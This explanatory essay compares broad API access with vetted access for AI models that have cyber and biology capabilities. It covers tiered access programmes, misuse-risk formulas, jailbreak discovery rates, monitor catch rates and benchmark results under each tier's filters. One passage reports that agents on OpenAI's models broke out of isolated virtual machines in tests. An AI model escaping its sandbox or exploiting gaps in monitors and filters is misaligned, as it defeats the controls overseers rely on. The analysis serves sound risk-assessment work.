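# Broad API access or vetted users: how the number of people who can reach an AI model affects misuse risk

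## Two ways of releasing a model with dangerous capabilities

Some AI models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Some can also help with advanced laboratory biology. Both abilities are dual use. An answer that lets a hospital's security team test its network would also let a criminal break into it, and the skills used to develop a gene therapy overlap with those used to make a dangerous virus. A company that has trained such a model has to decide who may use it, and for what.

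Under broad access, anyone who opens an account can use the model, usually with safeguards that block the most dangerous requests. Under vetted access, only people or organisations that the developer has checked and approved can use it, often with some of those safeguards turned off. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and GPT, were using both approaches at once for their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the leading labs were already converging on selective access in June.

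### Where the model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Under API (application programming interface) access, the file stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud partner such as Amazon or Google. The user has an account, sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. A chat app works the same way.

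Nearly everything a developer can do about misuse is possible because requests pass through machines it controls. It can read and store requests, refuse to answer them, and switch the model off for one account or for everybody. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended everybody's access to its two newest models, which it later restored.

A developer that releases downloadable weights gives up the power to monitor use and withdraw access. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note that a locally run model is hard or impossible for outsiders to monitor, and that a malicious user can adapt it unobserved. Taking the file down does not remove the copies people have already made, and filters that ran on the developer's servers do not apply to those copies.

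The same paper warns that a released model is not necessarily a usable one. At 2025 prices, the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, cost at least $200,000, and those for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 about $256,000. This is only a partial barrier for a lone amateur, since people can rent the hardware by the hour and some smaller models derived from DeepSeek's run on a personal computer. A polished chat interface lets people with no technical training use a closed model, and Solaiman and colleagues include malicious people among these users. A closed model with an easy interface may well reach more malicious people than an open one that needs expensive hardware.

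### From closed to open

Between a file that never leaves the building and a file anyone can download, developers have built several intermediate arrangements.

The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's staff run the model. In principle, the developer can see everything the model does and stop it. Before widening internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Such control matters because agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of isolated virtual machines and ran code on the host computers in controlled security tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

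A developer can also limit access to a short list of named partners. The best-known case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. It gave a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. The initial group reportedly had 40 to 50 organisations. By the summer Anthropic was expanding it to about 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). A developer with 50 partners knows who each one is, can watch their traffic and can end the arrangement. It sees much less of what happens inside a partner's own offices and, as with every form of access, it cannot take back what the model has already written, such as an exploit.

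A programme that takes applications can grow much larger. Each applicant asks for an access tier, a level of permitted use that depends on how thoroughly the developer has checked the user. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was an early example. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The developer still sees the requests and can link them to a real name, but it now depends on documents and on what applicants declare about themselves.

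General API access with safeguards does not require users to apply. The developer can still see each account's requests and close the account, but it knows much less about the person using it, who can try to open another account if the first is closed.

Published weights sit at the far end, and there the developer sees nothing and can undo nothing.

### One model, two releases

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards on, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both had the same price, so price did not limit access to the stronger version. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so even vetted users would get only the restricted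 capabilities relevant to their work.

The timing shows how much the decision to release a model depends on the developer's own judgement. Days before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a wider release needed safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. At the launch, it called its safeguards robust enough for general release.

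Fable 5 relies mainly on safeguard classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Distillation matters here because the rival model could be released to the public without comparable safeguards. A flagged request normally goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, instead of being refused, and the user is told. This fallback makes broad flagging less disruptive, and Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, including harmless ones. Even so, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any fallback in Anthropic's early data.

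Anthropic does not expect the classifiers to be perfect. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker before the method spreads. Catching attackers requires records, so it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default, because a series of requests can look suspicious even when each one looks innocent.

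### The current terms

Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as one model and says that the safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A stronger model, Opus 5.5, is available, so Anthropic presumably chose older models for these requests deliberately.

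Access to Mythos has changed more. It began with an invited group, and security professionals can now apply through the three tiers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. The lowest is open to individuals on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two days.

OpenAI's programme also has three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes their original form and illustrates the differences with sample requests. The default model declined to write a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw and offered defensive checks instead. The version for verified defenders wrote the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. That version declined a further request to run the attack against a live outside address, but the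 most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied. In August OpenAI named the two upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Level | Who can have it | What it allows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.2, no approval | Any paying user | General use; flagged cyber and biology requests go to weaker models | 30-day data retention by default |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check, multi-factor sign-in |
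| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of such work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI: Standard | Any account, subject to its plan | General use, including secure coding | Standard safeguards |
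| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 | Approval; individuals also need an identity check and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 as well, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval and stronger verification |

OpenAI officially has three access levels, but GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, is in practice a fourth. Users need separate approval for it on top of Daybreak Red, according to OpenAI's help pages.

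The checks are a form of know-your-customer (KYC) rule, like the identity and purpose checks banks run on new clients. An individual applying to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic also considers the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access, and takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

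Several rules concern the account more than the person, because anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's permissions. OpenAI's individual members must own a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's login keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will not accept long-lived keys. For many of these controls, though, an organisation only has to attest that it has them in place.

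Approved users still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all tiers, and keeps its biology safeguards on for cyber customers. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time. An organisation that exceeds its number of approved users automatically loses programme access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

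For now, some of the users with the fewest safeguards also leave the fewest records. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible programme customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors traffic inside the customer's own infrastructure.

### Two different comparisons

The question of whether misuse risk grows with the number of users can refer to two comparisons. The first keeps capability the same. If Anthropic sold Mythos 5.2, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to everyone who now uses Fable 5.2, only the number of people with access to that model would change. The second is the choice developers actually make, between giving the full capability to a few vetted users and giving a restricted version to many unvetted ones. The restricted version reaches more people but gives each of them less help,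 so the number of users alone doesn't show whether the overall risk is higher or lower.

With either kind of release, misuse risk depends on the number of would-be attackers, meaning users who would try to cause serious harm if the model helped, and on the uplift each of them gets, meaning how much the model raises their chance of success above what other tools already allow. Vetting is meant to reduce the number of would-be attackers, and safeguards are meant to reduce the uplift. Developers and policymakers also use the term marginal risk for the risk a release adds given the models and tools attackers already have. If a comparable model's weights were already public, the marginal risk would be lower for either kind of release.

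Press coverage tends to treat the two comparisons as one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) presented Fable 5 as the public version of a model that only a handful of organisations could use less than three months before. The report mentioned the safeguards, but someone who read only the headline would think the restricted model itself had been released to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* made a stronger claim in November. It told banks that GPT-6.2 gave any customer the capabilities OpenAI had reserved for approved security teams two weeks earlier, and that they must assume attackers now have the same tools as their defenders.

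Infobae reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter default limits on cyber requests and conceded that it was less useful than the older GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI also gave its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, further training in finding and exploiting flaws, so the gap between what the public and the vetted teams can use comes from training as well as safeguards. Anthropic's pair of models allows a cleaner comparison because the two differ only in their safeguards.

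Still, PYMNTS was partly right. GPT-6.2 and Fable can still write exploits behind their filters, so a user with a working jailbreak has something close to the vetted version without being vetted. How much a guarded public release differs from an open one therefore depends on how rare jailbreaks are, how much time they take and how quickly they are caught. If they take little effort and keep working, everyone with an account can get the full capability, as in an open release.

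## Why more users should mean more risk, and when they should not

The number of attacks a release leads to depends on how many people use the model, what share of them are would-be attackers, and how likely each attacker is to succeed with the help on offer. Multiplying these gives the expected number of successful attacks in a year:

expected successes = users × share who are would-be attackers × chance of success

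Some of these attackers would succeed without the model, using a search engine, a textbook or another company's chatbot. To find what the release adds, subtract their chance of success with those other tools:

added successes = users × share who are would-be attackers × (chance with the model − chance with other tools)

If nothing else changes, doubling the number of users doubles both results, which is the basic reason to expect more risk from broad access. But the safeguards and the share of users who are attackers usually change as well.

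Risk analysts often break risk into more factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. The shorter formula above treats an attacker's whole year as one attempt and counts successes instead of damage.

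### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the factors trade off, so they don't indicate how large the real risk is.

Suppose a developer gives a model's full capability to 10,000 vetted users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is a would-be attacker. The expected number of attackers in the group is 0.1, so there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that it includes at least one. With the safeguards off, an attacker has a 0.2 probability of succeeding in a year, so the expected number of successes is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

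The same developer could instead offer a version with safeguards to 10 million people without vetting them. If 1 in 10,000 is a would-be attacker, there are 1,000 attackers. If the safeguards limit each one's annual chance of success to 0.001, an average of one attacker succeeds each year.

| | Vetted access, safeguards off | Broad access, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
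| Share who are would-be attackers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Would-be attackers | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success for each | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Expected successes a year | 0.02 | 1 |
| Added successes a year, if other tools already give a chance of 0.0009 | about 0.02 | 0.1 |

The strong safeguards here cut each attacker's chance of success 200-fold, but the guarded release still leads to 50 times as many successes as the vetted one. Broad access multiplies the number of would-be attackers by 10,000 (1,000 times the users and ten times the share who would attack), so to break even the safeguards would have to cut each attacker's chance by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.00002. That factor does not depend on how capable the model is.

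This result depends heavily on the share of users who are attackers, which is very hard to observe. Murray and colleagues had trouble finding even the number of active cybercriminals, because criminals don't publish details of their operations. If only 1 in a million public users were a would-be attacker, the guarded release would have ten attackers and 0.01 successes a year, half as many as the vetted release.

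The last row of the table accounts for other tools. If attackers can already succeed with probability 0.0009 using those tools, the guarded model raises their chance by only 0.0001, and 1,000 attackers produce 0.1 added successes a year. The vetted figure barely changes because 0.2 is much larger than 0.0009, so broad access is now five times worse than vetted access, rather than 50 times worse.

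The target for the safeguards changes much more. For the two releases to add the same risk, the safeguards only need to cut an attacker's chance of success roughly 220-fold, to about 0.00092. Below 0.0009, the guarded model adds no risk, because an attacker would do better with the other tools. In this scenario, about 0.9 attacks a year succeed regardless of what this developer does.

### How safeguards lower an attacker's chance

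The example uses a single invented number for the effect of the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate that effect. The group includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a developer offers an AI assistant over an API and wants to show that the risk stays under a fixed limit.

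Their attackers are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt only counts if the novice puts in more than two weeks. The model has these parts:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- *D* is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- *T* is the time an attacker is willing to invest. It varies from person to person, and *f*(*t*) describes how common each length of time is.
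- *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after investing time *t*. There are three versions of this curve: one for a world without the assistant, one for the assistant without safeguards, and one for the assistant with them.
- *Q* is how many hazardous requests an attacker makes per day, say, when nothing gets in the way.
- *E*(*r*) is the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

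The yearly risk is then

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over lengths of effort, weighting each length by how many attackers would put in that much effort. Multiplying by *a* gives successes a year, and multiplying that by *D* gives damage. The uplift from the assistant is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow an attacker down, so the attacker still makes the same requests in the same order. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and safeguards add *E*(*r*) days to the first *r* requests, those requests take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The attacker then has the same chance of success as an attacker without safeguards has after *r*/*Q* days. For example (again with invented numbers), an attacker who needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day takes 20 days without safeguards.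 If getting 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days. Someone who gives up after a month would therefore get all 100 answers without safeguards but not with them.

Safeguards reduce risk in this model because the delay they cause leads some attackers to give up. They offer no protection against someone with unlimited time, and a given delay reduces risk much more when attackers are impatient than when they are persistent. The developer estimates the delay by paying a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests. To keep the main test practical, the developer adds time to the red team's score for each ban they would have received instead of banning their accounts. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

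Clymer and colleagues' published equations seem to contain an error. For the risk without any assistant, equation 2 uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. They define a no-assistant curve a few lines earlier but leave it out of the equations, and their description of the method clearly starts from a world with no assistant. As printed, the equations could never give a positive uplift, because they subtract the risk of the unguarded assistant from the risk of the guarded one, and safeguards can't make an attacker more successful. Using the no-assistant curve instead fixes the problem.

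### Does the number of attempts stay the same?

For comparing vetted with broad access, the more important limitation is the treatment of *a*, the number of attempts each year. Clymer and colleagues assume that *a* is fixed, that attempts are spread evenly over time, and that the number is the same with and without the assistant. When they simulate the sudden spread of a universal jailbreak, they also assume that the rate of attempts stays the same. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, in this case by choosing a high value for *a*. That is reasonable for checking whether a single release stays under a limit, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two releases, because broad access may change the number of people who try.

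A fixed *a* covers attackers who would have tried anyway and now do better, but leaves out people who try only because a capable assistant has made the attack look feasible. Each of these new attackers adds their whole chance of success, because without the model they would have done nothing, while an existing attacker adds only the increase the model gives them. In the worked example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attackers would never have tried without the model. The other 900 add 0.0001 expected successes each, or 0.09, and the 100 new attackers add 0.001 each, or 0.1. The total is 0.19, nearly double the earlier figure, although nobody's chance of success with the model has changed.

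Murray and colleagues do let the number of attempts grow. They define "volume uplift" as the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without it. Across the nine kinds of attack they modelled, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, volume generally rose, with the largest increases in amateur phishing and data theft by relatively unskilled criminals. In their ransomware scenarios, more attackers went after small companies, while the number targeting large companies hardly changed. Their results suggest that AI adds to risk by making attacks both more numerous and more effective, and none of their four factors dominated across the nine scenarios.

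These results are weak evidence. Human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The estimates apply to attackers with complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, as when safeguards have failed or the weights are public, and they don't account for any improvement in defence.

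### What counts as added risk

The subtraction in the formula gives the marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to downloadable models. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly compared such models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

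Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. Estimating it helps a developer avoid spending effort, and inconveniencing honest users, to block things that anyone can find elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) considers marginal risk because safety measures should be in proportion to it. The estimate can be very different depending on whether the developer compares its model with a world that has no modern AI or with the most dangerous model already available.

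Suppose each new model is compared only with the best one already out, and each of 20 successive releases raises an attacker's yearly chance of success by 0.0001. With 1,000 attackers, each release adds 0.1 successes a year, which might look acceptable, but together they add two. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Comparing the twentieth release with a world without AI would show the accumulated increase. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* addresses the same problem, and it reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which comparison they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations still have no shared baseline, so total risk could rise without anyone noticing.

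Companies have a financial reason to prefer the more forgiving comparison. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to their models' risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it would have to keep them stronger than the other developer's. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgements well, since they have limited information about rivals' models and even less about rivals' safeguards.

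Baselines can also disappear, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this difference to argue against comparing a new release only with other available models. In the worked example, if the tool that gave attackers a chance of 0.0009 were a rival's closed model and the rival withdrew it, the guarded model's added risk would rise from 0.1 successes a year to as much as 1. If the guarded model's developer had already published the weights, it could do nothing about the increase.

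### One user's discovery can serve everyone

With jailbreaks, an attacker's chance of success depends on how many other people use the model, because one person can find a method and post it online for everyone to copy.

Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given year. With 10,000 users, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. With 10 million users, the expected number who succeed is ten, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000.

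Clymer and colleagues point out that after a launch, many more people start looking for ways around a model's safeguards, and some share what they find without intending harm. Adding honest users could therefore raise every attacker's chance of success, even if would-be attackers were a tiny share of users. This matters mainly for guarded releases, because a vetted user whose safeguards are already off doesn't need a jailbreak.

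In the worked example, a jailbreak that everybody could use would return each of the 1,000 attackers to a 0.2 chance of success, for 200 successes a year. If attacks were quick and the developer took a month to fix the jailbreak, about 17 of those successes would happen before the fix. Slower attacks give the developer more time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to cross the limit because each attempt takes weeks or months of work. A developer that responded within one month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about attacks that take only a few days.

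Assuming that every user has the same one-in-a-million chance of finding a jailbreak is crude. Most users never try to break the safeguards, and a small number of skilled people who enjoy it probably find most of the jailbreaks. The risk therefore depends mainly on how many of those people a release reaches, and a public release of a famous model reaches nearly all of them. More users can also help the developer. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when they are cheap enough, and updates its filters every 24 hours. If most finders report what they find, a larger crowd could leave the safeguards stronger. So far, though, researchers still find universal jailbreaks in the most advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

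Large numbers also help attackers who share nothing with each other. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which dates from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4, gives a calculation for a model that can help with biology. Suppose human reviewers can read only the 0.1% of requests that an automatic monitor rates most suspicious, and a clever attacker's request has a 5% chance of being among them. If building a weapon takes 100 requests, the chance of catching the attacker on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Even a mediocre monitor is therefore enough when the attacker has to get past it 100 times.

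Redwood Research acknowledges that its plan is weak against a large number of attackers. With 200 attackers, about 1.2 would get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. With 1,000, as in the worked example, about six would get through. Redwood Research therefore proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people who tried to build bioweapons with the model, the developer should shut down that service or spend much more on monitoring. The plan also relies on identity checks to keep banned users from returning.

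### False alarms grow with traffic

Monitoring becomes harder as the number of users grows, even if the number of attackers stays the same. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions produces 100 false alarms in 10,000 such sessions and 100,000 in 10 million. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a single reviewer needs about a day to get through the first set and more than 1,000 working days to get through the second.

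Almost all of the monitor's flags are false alarms. If each of the 10 million users in the worked example has one session, and the monitor catches all 1,000 attackers, reviewers still get about 100 false alarms for every true one. The ratio is even worse among vetted users, where 100 alarms would include only 0.1 attackers on average. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher too, because a security tester's ordinary work looks a lot like an attack. But a developer can check all 100 alarms, and it can call the customers because it knows who they are.

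As traffic grows, a developer with a fixed number of reviewers has to check a smaller share of requests, so each harmful request is less likely to be caught. Redwood Research suggests reviewing about 0.01% of inputs on a company's main model for signs of cybercrime, a tenth of the share in its biology calculation. If the chance of catching each harmful request fell from 5% to 1%, the chance of catching an attacker who needs 100 requests would fall from 99.4% to 63%.

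Falling back to a weaker model avoids part of this problem because it needs no reviewer, but banning someone or reporting them to the police still requires human judgement. Solaiman and colleagues also note that refusals and false positives drive users away, and that competition pushes developers towards faster releases with less friction. A company with millions of customers therefore has a reason to make its filters less sensitive. Use in many languages also makes a widely available system harder to manage.

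### Attackers who would get in anyway

People determined to misuse a model go looking for access. Redwood Research estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are already employed as hackers for pay, and most of them could presumably open an ordinary account. Once every would-be attacker who wants the model has it, additional users add no attackers. The share of attackers then falls in inverse proportion to the number of users, so the product in the formula stays the same. In the worked example, going from 10 million to 20 million users without any new attackers would halve the share to 1 in 20,000, and the expected number of successes would stay at one a year.

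This is a good argument about the later stages of growth, but it applies much less to going from 10,000 vetted users to 10 million unvetted ones. Vetting exists to keep out people who would seek out the model to misuse it, so if it works at all, opening the model lets in attackers who had been excluded.

It's also hard to tell when everybody who would misuse a model already has access to it. Williams and colleagues consider a closely related question, whether a company adds to misuse risk by weakening its safeguards when an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available. They think the risk would stay the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

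The same doubts apply to a growing number of users. An attacker who doesn't know which model is most useful may use the best-known one, so a popular product can keep gaining attackers long after better models are available to knowledgeable criminals. Someone who already has an account for work can misuse it without the effort of switching. The argument also assumes a fixed set of attackers who seek the model out, which leaves out people who had no plan until they saw what the model could do. They arrive along with the other new users.

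Even if the number of attackers levels off, other effects of scale may not. At 10 million users, someone was already nearly certain to find a jailbreak, so adding users hardly raises the chance of a first discovery. It does shorten the wait for the next one after the developer fixes the first. With ten finders a year, the average wait is about five weeks, and with 20 it is less than three. False alarms also keep growing in proportion to traffic.

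It is more plausible that risk levels off as the number of users grows for misuse than for accidents. People can encounter accidental harms without looking for them, and Williams and colleagues note that harms such as bad health advice, or a chatbot worsening someone's mental illness, are likely to scale with the number of people exposed.

### Who the users are

The number of users is a poor guide to risk unless we also know who they are. In the worked example, 10,000 people who needed only an email address to sign up pose ten times the risk of 10,000 hospital and bank employees, and the difference could easily be larger.

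The opposite is also possible. A programme that offers help with writing exploits attracts people who want exploits, and the full capability makes each bad member more dangerous. If each would-be attacker has a 0.2 chance of success, five among the 10,000 vetted users are enough to produce one success a year, as many as the 1,000 attackers on the guarded public version. In this example, vetting therefore loses its advantage if 1 member in 2,000 is an attacker, including anyone using a stolen login.

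A developer also cannot assume that skilled attackers gain less from a model than amateurs do, and so worry less about a group of experts. Murray and colleagues found that AI does not consistently help either more than the other. Clymer and colleagues model only novices, so their risk estimate leaves out anyone with real experience, which matters most for a programme whose members are professionals.

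The number of users still matters. With the same checks, a programme twice as large should contain about twice as many would-be attackers. Checks also tend to get lighter as a programme grows beyond a short list of partners, so expanding it to reach more defenders probably raises the share of attackers too. Developers could roughly estimate that share by recording how many applicants they turn down and how many approved users they later remove.

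### When one success matters more than many

Each successful attack should be weighted by the damage it does, because a single engineered pandemic would do more harm than a very large number of thefts. This weighting can change which release is riskier. Clymer and colleagues use one value of damage, *D*, throughout, but an attacker with the full capability might do more damage than one who got only partial help from a guarded model. In the worked example, the two releases would cause equal expected harm if a success by a vetted user did 50 times as much damage as a success by a user of the guarded model.

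The number of attackers matters more when a single attack would do severe damage, provided that the model gives each attacker a real chance of success. When successful attacks are rare, the expected number is almost the same as the probability of at least one. An average of 0.02 a year means about a 2% chance of at least one attack in any year, and an average of 1 means about a 63% chance. That difference matters a great deal if one attack would be a catastrophe.

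The number of harmful requests a safeguard can acceptably let through depends on how severe the harm would be. Redwood Research estimates that hundreds of answered requests could be unacceptable for bioweapons. For cybercrime, where the danger is cheaper hacking, keeping damage under $100 million might only require limiting harmful requests to under about 100,000. A filter that lets a few hundred requests through might be good enough for cybercrime but disastrous for bioweapons. This is an argument for deciding access separately for each kind of capability, as Anthropic already does.

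Averages are also harder to trust for rare and severe harms. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues put to human experts, the mean estimate of total risk was higher than the middle half of the estimates because a few very bad possibilities pulled it up. This effect grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A developer that plans around the typical estimate would leave those possibilities out.

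*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is generally too little data on real harm from AI to test models of risk, but that the absence of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks. A formula that predicted one successful bioweapon attack a year from a model already on public sale would therefore have at least one badly wrong input. The same check would not work for cybercrime, because attacks happen so often that one extra success a year would go unnoticed.

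## Tests of safeguards and access tiers

The worked example used invented numbers for an attacker's chance of success with and without safeguards. Anthropic has since published measured numbers for its own models. On 6 October 2026, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, it released one model's results on one benchmark at each level of access.

### One benchmark at each level of access

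CyScenarioBench has ten challenges, each a multi-stage cyber operation that the model has to plan and carry out. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge under each tier's filters, or 50 attempts per tier. The filters for customers outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With Defense Access, the filters blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. With no safeguards, which represents Specialized Access, the success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

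| Filter setting | Completed | Rate | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 0 of 50 | 0% | Up to about 6% |
| Defense Access | 4 of 50 | 8% | About 3% to 19% |
| Red Team Access | 34 of 50 | 68% | About 54% to 79% |
| No safeguards | Not given | 67.6% | Not calculable |

The last column shows 95% ranges, assuming the 50 attempts were independent. The 67.6% figure can't come from 50 pass-or-fail attempts, since that would mean 33.8 successes, so Anthropic must have used a different number of attempts or given partial credit.

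The Defense Access filters cut the success rate about eightfold, while the Red Team Access filters made no measurable difference on this benchmark. For these tasks, Red Team Access relies on vetting, account controls and stored records to stop a bad user. The tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but none of the ten challenges triggered those blocks, so the run did not test them.

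Defense Access is also the only tier open to individuals, so it is probably the easiest to enter under false pretences. An impostor can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92^10). The attempts would also leave about nine blocked sessions in Anthropic's logs under a name the company had checked.

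The run used Opus 5.5, although approved users can also use a Mythos model. If a Mythos model needs fewer steps to finish a challenge, it may finish more of them before a filter reacts. The run also tested only the filters and did not measure how often Anthropic approves somebody it should have turned away.

The sample requests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* show that its access levels differ too, but they are not enough to calculate a success rate.

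### What 50 attempts can establish

After a result of 0 out of 50, a cautious reader can't rule out a true success rate a little under 6%. Even at 6%, 50 failures in a row would happen about one time in 22 (0.94^50 is roughly 0.045).

Even that is too generous, because the five attempts at each challenge start from the same task and probably tend to succeed or fail together. If all five always had the same result, the run would amount to ten observations, and zero successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The real figure lies somewhere between these two. The Defense Access result is ambiguous for the same reason. Four successes on one challenge would suggest that the filters consistently miss one kind of operation, while four successes spread over four challenges would suggest that they occasionally miss operations of any kind.

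The worked example called for a roughly 220-fold reduction, which would lower the success rate from 67.6% to about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, Anthropic would need nearly 1,000 independent attempts without a success. The 50 attempts it made support a reduction of about 12-fold.

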